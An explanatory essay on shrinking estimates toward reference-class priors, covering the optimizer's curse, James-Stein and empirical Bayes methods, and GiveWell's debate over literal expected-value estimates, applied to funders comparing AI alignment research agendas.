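# Shrinking estimates of alignment research agendas toward reference-class priors

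## How estimates are shrunk toward a prior

A funder of AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, often has enough money for only one of two research agendas. A research agenda is a line of work with a stated problem, a method and a reason to expect the method to help. To choose between them, the funder estimates each agenda's value, meaning the good it would do per dollar or per year of a researcher's time. The funder usually does this by multiplying guesses about how likely the problem is to arise, how likely the method is to work, how likely AI developers are to adopt it and how much harm that would prevent. The product can easily be a hundred times the value of ordinary research, and it can just as easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

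Shrinkage is a statistical method for adjusting such estimates. The funder begins with a prior, the distribution of values she would expect before looking at this agenda's details. She then moves her estimate toward the prior's mean. The less reliable the estimate, the further she moves it. Combining the prior and the estimate gives her a new distribution, called the posterior. Statisticians have applied the method to batting averages and disease rates, and decision analysts later proposed it for choosing among projects.

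### Inside view and outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information a forecaster may have. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of other novels. A forecaster who relies on singular information takes what they called an internal approach, now usually called the inside view. One who relies on distributional information takes the external approach, or outside view, and the past cases she consults are her reference class.

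Their example of combining the two is an editor who likes a manuscript better than 19 out of 20 comparable books and would therefore predict sales in the top 5%, but who would also admit that book sales are very hard to predict. His best forecast lies between the top-5% figure and the average for books of that type. The weaker the link between his past impressions and actual sales, the closer to the average it should be. If there were no link, he should forecast the average for every book.

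Kahneman and Tversky offered their corrective procedure as a suggestion that nobody had yet evaluated systematically. They acknowledged that some problems, such as predicting when leukemia will be cured, are nearly unique, so the forecaster has only the details of the case to go on. An alignment researcher could say the same of her agenda. But Kahneman and Tversky also noted that knowing a case well, or being intensely involved in it, can hide the relevance of comparable cases, so her sense that her agenda has no precedent is weak evidence that it has none. Deciding which precedents belong in the reference class is a separate and often harder question.

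### Why the highest estimate disappoints

Even an unbiased funder has reason to distrust her top estimate. Suppose she considers three options, each worth exactly zero, and estimates each with a normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation (SD) of one. Each estimate is right on average, but she picks the highest of the three, which averages 0.85. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The optimizer's curse is the expected overestimate of an option chosen because its estimate was highest.

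The overestimate grows with the number of options. In Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, it is 0.56 SDs for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. If a funder compares ten equally good agendas, and each estimate has an error SD of one on a log10 scale, so that a typical error is a factor of ten, the top estimate will typically exceed the truth by a factor of about 35 (10 to the power 1.54), even though the funder made no mistake in any individual estimate.

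The proof does not require normally distributed errors or equal true values. Here, "the pick" is the option with the highest estimate, and "the best" is the option with the highest true value.

- The pick's true value cannot exceed the best option's true value. So the pick's overestimate is at least as large as the gap between the pick's estimate and the best option's true value.
- The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate. So that gap is at least as large as the best option's own overestimate.
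- With unbiased estimates, the best option's own overestimate averages zero. The pick's overestimate therefore averages zero or more.

The size of the overestimate depends on how far apart the options' true values are. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a summary of the idea on the forum LessWrong, correctly objected that three options of identical value are a special case, and that the curse matters less when true values vary widely. But the effect shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their paper also covered three options with equally spaced true values, and a simulation error made the overestimate in that case look too small. Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, gives an expected overestimate of 0.54 error SDs at a spacing of one error SD, where the original paper had 0.22. At a spacing of two, it gives 0.21, where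 the original had 0.05. The overestimate at a spacing of one occurs even though the funder picks the truly best option 73% of the time.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options share errors. Smith and Winkler imagined two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the funder will pick it. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the estimates are either both too high or both too low, with equal probability, so picking the higher one adds no bias. Estimates of alignment agendas may well share errors. For example, if two estimates rest on the same wrong guess about when dangerous AI systems will arrive, both will be off, but the error will affect the comparison between them less than it affects either estimate.

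### The formula

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy and combine it with a prior before choosing, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The arithmetic is simple when both the prior and the errors are normally distributed.

Let the agenda's true value be v. Before any analysis the funder expects v to follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance P, the prior variance. Her estimate is x, which equals v plus an error with mean zero and variance E, the error variance. Bayes' rule makes the posterior probability of any candidate value v proportional to its prior probability times the probability of seeing the estimate x if v were true. For normal distributions that product is

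exp( −(v − m)² / 2P ) × exp( −(x − v)² / 2E )

The exponents add up to a quadratic in v, so the posterior is normal as well, and its mean is the value of v at which the product peaks. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (v − m)/P = (x − v)/E. Solving for v gives the shrinkage formula:

**posterior mean = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean**

**w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)**

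The shrinkage weight w is the share of the final figure that comes from the estimate. If the estimate has no error, w is 1 and the final figure equals the estimate. When the error variance equals the prior variance, w is one half. As the error variance grows, w falls toward zero and the final figure approaches the reference-class mean. The posterior variance is w times the error variance.

An unadjusted estimate has an expected squared error equal to the error variance. If the prior is right, shrinkage reduces this to w times the error variance. The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* gives the case in which the prior and error variances are equal, where shrinkage halves the expected squared error.

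The formula assumes that nobody has already shrunk the estimate. Many researchers who write down "10x" first got a higher number and lowered it because it looked too good. Shrinking that number again at the full rate counts the prior twice.

### Two agendas, with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Agenda values plausibly differ by multiples, so the funder works in log10 units, where 0 is the value of the median agenda, 1 is ten times that value and 2 is a hundred times. Her prior has a mean of 0 and an SD of 0.5, so she expects about two thirds of agendas to be within a factor of three of the median.

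Agenda A is a speculative theoretical program with an estimated value of 100x and an error SD of 1. Agenda B extends a technique that already works on smaller systems. It has an estimated value of 10x and an error SD of 0.25, or a factor of about 1.8. The weight is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2 for A and 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8 for B.

| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 100x (2 in log10 units) | 10x (1 in log10 units) |
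| Error SD | 1 | 0.25 |
| Shrinkage weight | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Posterior mean in log10 units | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Posterior median value | 2.5x | 6.3x |
| Posterior mean value | about 4.3x | about 7.2x |

Agenda A looked ten times better than B before shrinkage but looks worse after it. Shrinkage divides A's expected value by about 23 and B's by 1.4.

The table gives both a median and a mean because the two differ when log units are converted back to ordinary ones. On the log scale, A's posterior is symmetric around 0.4, with an SD of about 0.45. This puts the median at 2.5x, with 7.0x one SD above it and 0.9x one SD below. The upper value is 4.5 from the median and the lower value only 1.6, so the mean is higher than the median. For a normal distribution on the log10 scale, the mean is the median times 10 to the power (1.15 × posterior variance). A's posterior variance is 0.2 and B's is 0.05, so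 using the mean instead of the median raises A's estimate more. A funder who wants to do the most good in expectation should compare means. However, the mean depends on how likely very large values are, and a normal curve will understate it if agenda values have a heavy tail, with extreme values much more common than the curve allows.

The reversal is fairly robust to the size of A's estimate, which would have to be about 1,400x for A to match B's mean. It is much less robust to the prior. If the prior SD were 0.65 instead of 0.5, the two agendas would tie on mean value. At a prior SD of 1, A's posterior mean is about 38x and B's about 10x, so the funder should pick A. The choice therefore depends on whether agendas really differ from each other by factors of three or by factors of ten, and neither proposal contains that information.

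### When shrinkage changes the choice

The ranking reversed in the example because the errors were unequal. If every agenda has the same error variance and the same prior, every agenda gets the same w and the ranking doesn't change. The difference between any two posterior means on the log scale is then w times the difference between their estimates, so it has the same sign, and converting to ordinary units multiplies every value by the same factor. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, makes the related point that the curse is an overly optimistic view of the chosen option, which may still have been the right one to choose.

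Shrinkage can still change what the funder does if she has a threshold or something else to spend the money on. Two agendas with estimates of 100x and 30x, both with an error SD of 1 and the same prior as before, have posterior means of about 4.3x and 3.4x. If the funder also has a well-understood grant known to be worth 5x, she should make that grant, although both raw estimates are far above 5x. The shrunken estimates can also affect the size of a grant or a decision to wait for better proposals.

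Unequal errors are common in real data, and shrinkage can then change the ranking of the estimates. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, shrank the measured rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities of El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate was 29% above the level expected for the ages of the people tested, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. The next city was 21% above, with a standard error of 4 points. Shrinkage reduced the first city's figure to 3.5% and the next city's only to 19%, because the first city's data gave almost no information about its true rate.

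The blogger titotal simulated the same problem for charities in *The best cause will disappoint you* (February 2026). Each charity's true effect is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and an SD of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Estimates have an error SD of 50 for the fifteen "grounded" charities and 200 for the fifteen "speculative" ones. The speculative charities are no better on average, but the evaluator knows less about them. Over ten thousand runs, an evaluator who funds the charity with the highest estimate picks a speculative one 93% of the time, and in most runs this is the wrong choice. She would save nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the speculative charities.

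The formula accounts for that factor of two. Speculative estimates spread twice as widely as grounded ones, so the highest of fifteen estimates averages about 388 lives for the speculative group and 194 for the grounded group. The shrinkage weights are 0.2 and 0.8, the same as for agendas A and B because the ratios of error to prior SD are the same. Multiplying each average by its weight shows that the top speculative charity actually saves about 78 lives on average and the top grounded one about 155. An evaluator who applies the weights before choosing picks a grounded charity 90% of the time in titotal's runs and chooses correctly between the two leaders 75% of the time. She also does better, on average, than one who never looks at the speculative group, because a speculative estimate is occasionally high enough to rank first even after an 80% cut.

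This result depends on the simulation giving speculative and grounded options the same spread of true effects, so it is not a general case against speculative work. titotal stresses that only the ratio of the spread of errors to the spread of true effects matters. If speculative options have four times the error and also four times the spread in true value, they deserve the same weight as grounded ones. Someone who favors an ambitious alignment agenda can therefore accept the mathematics and reply that ambitious agendas differ most in true value. That reply is coherent, but it is a claim about a reference class and needs evidence from that class.

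### Learning the prior from comparable cases

Empirical Bayes is a way to estimate the prior from data on many comparable cases and then shrink each case's estimate toward it. If errors are independent of true values, the variance of the estimates equals the prior variance plus the error variance. Suppose the funder has log-scale estimates for many agendas, knows that each has an error variance of 1, and finds that the estimates have a variance of 1.25. The prior variance is then about 0.25, the value assumed in the invented example. The average of the estimates serves as the prior mean.

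The mathematical result behind this practice predates the name "optimizer's curse". In *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961), James and Stein proved that when someone estimates three or more quantities at once, with normal errors of equal variance, a shrunken set of estimates has a lower expected total squared error than the raw set, whatever the true values are. This holds even if the quantities are unrelated and don't come from a common distribution, but the gain can be large when they do. The textbook chapter on the James–Stein estimator gives an example with 20 quantities and equal prior and error variances. The raw estimates have an expected total squared error of 20. Shrinkage with a perfectly known prior reduces it to 10, and shrinkage with a prior learned from the same 20 estimates reduces it to 11.5. Not knowing the prior in advance therefore adds little error, at least when there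 are 20 comparable cases and the errors are well understood.

Efron and Morris gave the best-known demonstration. They took the batting averages of 18 major-league baseball players over their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season and tried to predict each player's average for the rest of it. The 18 early averages varied only slightly more than luck alone would produce, so the method gave a weight of 0.209 to a player's own record and 0.791 to the group average. Shrinking reduced the total squared prediction error from 17.56 to 5.01 on the scale they used, and the shrunken estimate was closer than the raw average for 15 of the 18 players.

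The method is easy to apply and check in baseball, because the laws of chance give the error variance of a batting average almost exactly and the rest of the season shows how accurate the estimates were. A funder of alignment research has no such formula, so she would have to learn the size of her errors from cases in which somebody recorded an estimate and later measured the outcome.

Roberto Clemente was one of the three players for whom shrinkage did worse. He had hit .400 in his first 45 at-bats, shrinkage lowered his estimate to .290, and he went on to hit .346. Efron and Morris had included him because an unusually good hitter would be a hard case for the method. The textbook chapter repeats the exercise with a partly artificial version of the data, based on 90 at-bats, and simulates the early season a thousand times. Shrinkage reduces total error but increases the error for four players,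 the two with the highest true averages and the two with the lowest. Clemente's shrunken average falls below his true one in all thousand runs. Capping the change in each estimate at one error SD reduces his typical error from .077 to .056, compared with .049 without shrinkage, and keeps most of the gain for the other players.

Supporters of an agenda with a very high estimate can make Clemente's complaint, that a rule which works well on average will undervalue the rare case that really is outstanding. Clemente's complaint was justified because he had led his league in batting in several earlier seasons, and that record was independent of those first 45 at-bats. Anyone who followed baseball would have grouped him with other exceptional hitters and shrunk his average toward theirs. A high estimate cannot justify the complaint for an agenda, because the estimate is the number whose reliability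 is in doubt.

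## GiveWell's 2011 case against literal expected-value estimates

A donor choosing between charities usually cannot learn her prior from the data, as Efron and Morris could. In August 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that she has to shrink her estimates anyway. His GiveWell post, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*, drew long replies, many about what the prior should be.

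### The practice Karnofsky opposed

Karnofsky criticized what he called "explicit expected-value" decision-making, in which a donor estimates that a program does V units of good per dollar. She admits that the figure is very rough but thinks it is as likely to be too low as too high, so she takes V as the expected value. If she knows little about the charity running the program, she supposes that it wastes 75% of its money and concludes that a quarter of V is still excellent.

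Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages donations to highly effective charities, had argued this way in 2010 for the charity Deworm the World. He used the estimate in DCP2, a reference work on the cost-effectiveness of health programs, that deworming costs $3.40 per disability-adjusted life-year, roughly a year of healthy life. Crouch supposed that the 26% of the charity's spending outside its deworming programs did no good. This raised the cost to $4.60, which still compared well with other health programs, so he thought donors could recommend the charity without examining the rest of its work. He made this cautious assumption about the charity's spending but did not adjust the $3.40 estimate itself.

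Karnofsky also had in mind people who thought that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because the stakes are so high that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. A funder could make the same argument for almost any alignment agenda.

A donor who takes expected-value estimates literally has no reason to prefer a well-grounded estimate to a wild guess. Karnofsky imagined someone who can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but who guesses that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. If she goes by the estimates alone, she lets the child drown. She also has little reason to pay for a check on her guess, and charities seeking money from such donors have an incentive to announce high-value programs and disclose little about their results.

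### Ten average reviews

Karnofsky's simplest example of a better method came from BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by users' reviews. For a beer with v reviews, the site computed

score = v/(v + 10) × the beer's own average + 10/(v + 10) × 3.66

where 3.66 was the average for all beers on its list. This amounts to giving every beer ten average reviews to start with. A beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88. Applied to restaurants, the same formula would rank one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars well above one with three five-star reviews.

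Karnofsky pointed out that the site gave no reason for choosing ten, and he did not see what a reason would look like. Empirical Bayes gives a basis for choosing the number. Averaging v reviews divides the error variance of a single review by v, so the shrinkage weight is v/(v + m), where m is the variance among reviews of the same beer divided by the variance in true quality between beers. The site could estimate both variances from its own data.

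Adjusting an estimate toward a prior is harder for charities. A donor could compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, health charities, all charities or all altruistic spending, and Karnofsky noted that nobody had the average for any of these groups. Charities also have no review count to show how reliable an estimate is.

### Amodei's derivation

Karnofsky therefore described an estimate's reliability by the standard deviation of its error, and he asked Dario Amodei to work out the mathematics. In the derivation GiveWell published, the measured cost-effectiveness is the true value multiplied by an error. The true value and the error are both lognormal, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. Taking logs turns the product into a sum, and Bayes' rule then gives the shrinkage formula from the previous section.

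In Amodei's example, men's heights average 69 inches with an SD of 3, and somebody measures two men with an instrument whose error SD is 30 inches. The measurements are 100 inches for Allan and 20 for Bob. The shrinkage weight is about 0.01, so the best estimates are 69.3 inches for Allan and 68.5 for Bob. A fivefold difference in the measurements becomes a difference of about 1% in the estimates. Amodei concluded that a well-supported twofold difference can outweigh a tenfold difference between two poor measurements. Crouch had done the opposite, setting aside open questions about the charity because the cost figure was so good.

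The charts in Karnofsky's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* showed a prior with mean 0 and SD 1 and an estimate of 10. When the error SD is also 1, the posterior mean is 5. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who had long argued for work on what he called Friendly AI, objected in the comments on the LessWrong copy. He said that such a prior and estimate cannot both be right, and that the proper response is to admit confusion instead of computing a compromise. His objection is sound numerically, because if both were right, estimates would have an SD of about 1.4, and one as high as 10 would turn up about once in a trillion cases.

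His objection does not apply to very rough estimates. With an error SD of 10, an estimate of 10 is unremarkable, and the posterior mean is about 0.1. But the objection does give a funder a useful check. Before she shrinks an estimate, she can ask whether it is plausible given her prior and her error SD. The two invented agendas in the previous section pass this check, since each estimate is 1.8 SDs above the prior mean.

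### When a larger claim earns a smaller value

Karnofsky then discussed a puzzle called Pascal's Mugging. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. However unlikely the threat, paying has the higher expected value if the number of victims is large enough.

In Karnofsky's model, the prior for the value of an action has mean 0 and SD 1, so values are in units of prior SDs above the average action. Someone claims a value of X on such thin grounds that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X, and Karnofsky set the error SD to X as well. The shrinkage weight is then 1/(1 + X²), and the posterior mean is

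X × 1/(1 + X²) = X/(X² + 1)

| Claimed value X | Shrinkage weight | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The posterior mean peaks at 0.5 when X is 1, then falls, approaching 1/X as X grows. Karnofsky said this matched his instincts in GiveWell's follow-up that November, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. If he had calculated that bednets save a life for $0.0001, he would have assumed he had made a mistake.

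The fall in the posterior mean depends on the assumption that the error SD grows in step with the claim. If the error SD stays at 10, claims of 10, 100 and 1,000 have posterior means of about 0.1, 1 and 10. With normal errors of a fixed size, the posterior mean never falls as the estimate rises, whatever the shape of the prior, because its slope is the posterior variance divided by the error variance, which cannot be negative. Amodei's derivation used a fixed error, so it does not by itself produce the fall.

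Karnofsky argued in defense that back-of-the-envelope estimates have a roughly constant chance of being worthless. He saw no reason to think the right answer was less likely to be zero when the claim was 500 than when it was 5, and keeping that chance constant requires an error SD proportional to the estimate, X. Toby Ord, the philosopher who founded Giving What We Can, doubted that the error grows so fast and suggested X/2 or the square root of X. Karnofsky correctly answered that X/2 doesn't change the basic pattern. The posterior mean still rises and then falls, though its peak moves to X = 2 and doubles to 1. The square root changes more, because the posterior mean becomes X/(1 + X), which keeps rising with X but never exceeds 1.

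Which version fits an alignment agenda depends on how its estimate became so large. Suppose a proposal reaches a higher figure by multiplying in more guesses, each of which raises the estimate by the same factor. If the guesses err independently, the error variance on a log scale grows in proportion to the log of the claim, so the error SD grows with the square root of that log, as Ord suggests. If one person's optimism has inflated every guess, the error SD grows in direct proportion to the log of the claim, and Karnofsky's result holds. In that case, with the earlier prior SD of 0.5 in log10 units, a claim of 10x that could be off by a factor of ten shrinks to a median of 1.6x, while a claim of 100x that could be off by a factor of a hundred shrinks to 1.3x.

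Additional independent estimates raise the highest possible posterior mean. If K independent estimates all give X, each with an error SD of X, the combined error variance is X²/K and the maximum posterior mean is √K/2, which is 0.5 for one estimate and 1 for four. Karnofsky warned that formal estimates are seldom independent, because they tend to share data and simplifications. He preferred to look at a charity from several angles and find places where its story could turn out false. By the same reasoning, four colleagues who accept the same account of how AI systems become dangerous are not four independent sources on an agenda built on that account.

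### The shape of the prior

Ord accepted the principle, writing that if someone scores 150 on one IQ test, you should expect a lower score on the next. He said that Giving What We Can already adjusted its estimates informally and quoted raw figures in public because it had computed no others. Karnofsky was unconvinced, since the group's ranking of charities seemed to follow DCP2's figures exactly and it had published nothing on how large the errors in those figures might be. The next year, Giving What We Can modeled measurement error in DCP2's figures in *Estimating the Effectiveness of DCP2* (2012).

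Ord mainly disagreed about the prior's shape. Some health programs do harm, which a lognormal distribution cannot represent, and some save nearly as much money as they cost, so their value per dollar has almost no upper limit. He later added that even a lognormal prior made successes as large as smallpox eradication and the Green Revolution, which greatly raised crop yields, too unlikely. Carl Shulman, another commenter, objected to a normal prior because a donor who held one could never be convinced that a charity was a hundred times as good as one at the 90th percentile. Error or fraud would always seem more likely, even for smallpox vaccination in hindsight.

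Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior over lives saved was unreasonable and defended the lognormal as an approximation. He thought the important question was whether the prior chance of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. It may not if the values of agendas have a heavy tail, and very high estimates should then be shrunk less than his model shrinks them. He also did not think that priors rule out high-stakes work. When *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity* challenged both of his posts in 2013, he replied that he had always agreed with its title. He wrote that a vast possible gain neither disqualifies a giving opportunity nor shows that it is a good one.

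### Flat discounts and absent priors

Many donors who notice that their estimates look too good multiply them by a round figure such as 10%. Karnofsky objected that the right discount depends on how weak the estimate is, how strong the prior is and how far apart the two are, and a flat figure reflects none of these. In his model of rough claims, the correct multiplier is the shrinkage weight in the table. A 10% multiplier is right when X is 3, too low when X is 1 and ten times too high when X is 10. Even assuming a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless is not always cautious enough. For a claim of a million prior SDs, that discount leaves 100 SDs, while Karnofsky's formula leaves one millionth of an SD.

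An estimate's distance from the prior matters even when two estimates are equally reliable. With a shrinkage weight of 0.2 on a log scale, an estimate of 10 times the prior is divided by about 6, and one of 100 times the prior by about 40. A flat discount ignores this distance and leaves every ranking unchanged, so it would keep the hypothetical agenda A ahead of B.

Karnofsky made the same criticism of a paper by Ord on the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord replied that his method was Bayesian but used a prior that was neither normal nor lognormal. He had a point, because if an estimate is either exactly right or worthless, multiplying it by the probability that it is right gives the correct expected value. But that probability must take into account how large the claim is, and a fixed 10% does not.

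Other donors say that they have no prior, or only a very weak one, so they can take rough estimates more or less literally. Karnofsky answered that everyone has seen the results of some of their own actions. That experience supports only a wide prior, but even a wide prior greatly changes an estimate whose error is wider. If a funder's estimate of an agenda has an error SD of a factor of ten, she can take it almost literally, with a shrinkage weight of 0.9, only if her prior SD is a factor of a thousand. Few people who say they have no prior would defend the implication that about a third of agendas are either more than a thousand times better than the median or more than a thousand times worse.

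### Barry's calculation

In the comments on the GiveWell post, David Barry, a reader with no ties to GiveWell or Giving What We Can, tried to show how much the prior matters. He started from a rounded DCP2-style estimate of $100 per life saved for charities treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. He assumed that charities' costs per life saved are lognormal and that $100 would put a charity in the top 5%, or 1.65 SDs better than the median. If the middle 95% of charities cover four orders of magnitude, one SD is a factor of ten and the median is about $4,500 per life saved. If they cover only one order of magnitude, the median is about $260. Barry thought the wide spread represented GiveWell's view and the narrow one Giving What We Can's.

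These figures are medians of the prior. Barry used the estimate to set the prior's center and then reported that center, without specifying an error SD or weighting the estimate against the prior. That center is the answer for a charity about which the $100 figure gives no further information. A few days later he wrote that he had missed the need to adjust the DCP2 estimate itself.

The table adds the missing step, assuming the $100 estimate's error has an SD of a factor of ten. The third column keeps Barry's prior medians. The last column sets the prior median at $4,500 regardless of the spread, as a donor would if she had learned it from other charities.

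| Spread of the middle 95% of charities | Barry's figure | Full update, Barry's median | Full update, median fixed at $4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | $260 | $240 | $3,600 |
| 2 orders | $670 | $460 | $2,100 |
| 3 orders | $1,700 | $620 | $1,100 |
| 4 orders | $4,500 | $670 | $670 |

Barry's answers differ by a factor of 17, but with the update they differ by a factor of less than three. The answers in the last column also move in the opposite direction from his. When charities differ more, an excellent one is more believable, so the answer moves closer to $100. Barry got the opposite result because he held the estimate's rank fixed, so a wider spread put the typical charity further below it. His conclusion that the prior is very important still holds, but the answer depends on more than the spread. A funder also has to estimate the middle of the reference class, using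 evidence other than the estimate she is checking.

### Judgment or formula

Karnofsky did not want donors to run such calculations routinely. He thought his mind drew on many reference classes and that a formal prior, limited to what he could name and justify, would often be less accurate than his gut. He conceded that a gut feeling can be an excuse for believing what one wants, and that outsiders can check a formula. When the formula is very rough, though, he preferred to state his intuition openly and correct it through discussion. Amodei agreed, adding that people can easily forget their caveats once they write down probabilities.

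One commenter, Jonah S., objected that the true values of philanthropic projects plausibly differ by many orders of magnitude and that unaided intuition is often insensitive to such differences. Another cited research by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, in which crude formulas that add up a few scores beat expert judgment in many fields. Karnofsky replied that expected-value calculations are different because they are often complicated and full of guesses. That is fair, but it is a weaker argument against shrinkage itself, which combines two numbers by a fixed rule. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that informal comparison of charities also involves uncertainty, possible bias and something like a search for the best option. A funder who picks the agenda she feels best about is therefore also exposed to the optimizer's curse.

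Karnofsky's judgment drew on GiveWell's investigations of many charities. He reported that the more GiveWell dug into a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found. Its check of DCP2 fit that pattern, and by November it had found major problems. By contrast, a researcher judging her own alignment agenda would get her prior from the same intuition that supplied the guesses in her estimate.

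Suppose this intuition makes everything look ten times better than it is. If it inflates both the estimate and the prior, the final figure is ten times too high at any shrinkage weight, because both numbers in the average have the same bias. If the prior instead comes from an independent record and the weight is 0.2, as for agenda A, the final figure is only 1.6 times too high.

Yudkowsky's comment shows how this can happen. He agreed with Karnofsky that nobody should bother with a small probability of a large impact. But he exempted work on AI, because he thought smarter-than-human AI would very likely have an extremely large impact and did not accept that nothing could be done about it. He may well have been right, but a funder who doubts his estimate cannot use the same convictions to check it.

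For research agendas, Karnofsky's preference for judgment is sound only when the judge has followed many agendas to their outcomes and did not devise the one in question. That judge should still write down the reference class, its middle and its spread before reading the proposal's estimate, so that others can dispute them. GiveWell later moved partway toward explicit adjustment. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, it prefers lowering doubtful inputs inside a model to adjusting the final figure.

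## GiveWell's discount on deworming and its later checks on grants

GiveWell discounts the inputs to its models by very different amounts, depending on how much it trusts the evidence for each. The models multiply the size of a health problem by the amount of help a dollar buys and by the effect of that help on the problem. GiveWell expresses the result as a multiple of the good the same money would do if given as cash to poor households. Some of its biggest discounts are on effects reported in published trials.

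### Three discounts and what they imply

The claim that deworming children raises their adult income rests mainly on one trial in Kenya, by Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer, and its follow-ups, as the Happier Lives Institute noted in *Deworming and decay*. Ten years after the trial, former pupils who had received an average of 2.4 extra years of treatment earned 15% more outside farming, according to GiveWell. GiveWell now pools three rounds of surveys and puts the headline effect at about a 10% increase in annual income.

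GiveWell multiplies the estimated effect of deworming on income by 0.13 because nobody has replicated the result elsewhere, and because the gain seems too large given how little deworming changed things that might raise income, such as years of schooling.

For vitamin A supplements, GiveWell multiplies the reduction in child deaths by 0.74. Many of the trials date from the 1980s and 1990s, before researchers routinely registered their plans in advance. GiveWell is also unsure how the supplements save lives, since they should work mainly by reducing measles and diarrhea, but their measured effect on those diseases is smaller than expected from the fall in deaths. GiveWell adjusts the effect of seasonal malaria chemoprevention (preventive drugs given to young children in the malaria season) only slightly, because the randomized trials were well conducted and reasonably consistent.

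If the funder expects no effect on average before seeing the evidence (a prior mean of zero), each factor equals the shrinkage weight w. Rearranging the formula for w gives error variance / prior variance = 1/w − 1, and the square root of this is the ratio of the error SD to the prior SD.

| Program | Factor | Implied error SD, if the prior mean is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Deworming (income) | 0.13 | 2.6 times the prior SD |
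| Vitamin A (child deaths) | 0.74 | 0.6 times the prior SD |
| Malaria chemoprevention | close to 1 | close to zero |

GiveWell's actual prior for deworming is above zero. *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* puts the plausible effect in the Kenyan trial at about 1% before counting the trial's income result and about 1.4% afterward. The result was nine or ten percentage points above the prior but raised the estimate by less than half a point, which implies a weight of about 0.04 on the result and an error SD about five times the prior SD. A fixed factor of 0.13 and the formula with a 1% prior give the same estimate for this trial, but any flat discount is right for only one size of claim. Had the trial found a 20% gain, the fixed factor would give 2.6% and the formula would give 1.8%.

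Staff set these factors largely by judgment, usually without specifying a prior distribution, and in 2022 GiveWell called such adjustments "ad hoc". The factors also account for bias, while the formula assumes that errors average zero. For example, GiveWell steeply discounts the estimated effect of treating acute malnutrition because the studies, which were not randomized for ethical reasons, may overstate the benefit. Larger studies of the same kind would reduce the noise but not the bias.

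A staff memo, *Deworming replicability adjustment (JS)*, converted each of deworming's effects on nutrition, cognition and schooling into an expected change in income and compared these with the direct income result. A funder of alignment research can do something similar. If a training method is supposed to prevent deception in future AI systems, she can ask how much it has changed the behavior of current ones, and whether a change of that size makes the larger claim plausible.

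### Adjusting the inputs or the total

Noah Haber's *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem* won one of the two first prizes in GiveWell's 2022 contest for criticism of its models. Haber argued that GiveWell funded a program whenever its best guess cleared a threshold, however uncertain that guess was, and that this favored uncertain and weaker programs. He proposed giving the inputs probability distributions, simulating the model many times and judging each program by a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th, which the program has an 80% chance of exceeding.

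GiveWell replied that its inputs already reflected its skepticism, so a further penalty for uncertainty would push its figures below what it believed. Agendas A and B, the invented examples with estimates of 100x and 10x, show the problem with using a fixed percentile. The 20th percentile of a normal distribution is 0.84 SDs below the mean. If the funder ignores her prior and takes the 20th percentile of the raw estimates, A scores 14x and B 6x, so she still picks A, although shrinkage ranks B higher. If she takes the 20th percentile after shrinkage, A scores only 1.1x, a quarter of its posterior mean value of 4.3x. The rule corrects too little in the first case and too much in the second because it ignores how far the estimate is from the prior and whether somebody has already shrunk it.

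A percentile rule also works poorly for long shots. If an agenda has a 10% chance of success and no value otherwise, its 20th-percentile value is zero, however valuable success would be. A funder who wants to do the most good in expectation would have to reject the rule.

GiveWell accepted that it could, in principle, remove the skeptical adjustments from its models and instead shrink each program's final cost-effectiveness estimate toward a prior for that program. It preferred to adjust inputs because its staff have a better sense of deworming's plausible effect on income than of a deworming program's plausible cost-effectiveness. A single correction at the end would also leave GiveWell with no best guess about deworming's effect on income, and would make bad assumptions easier to miss.

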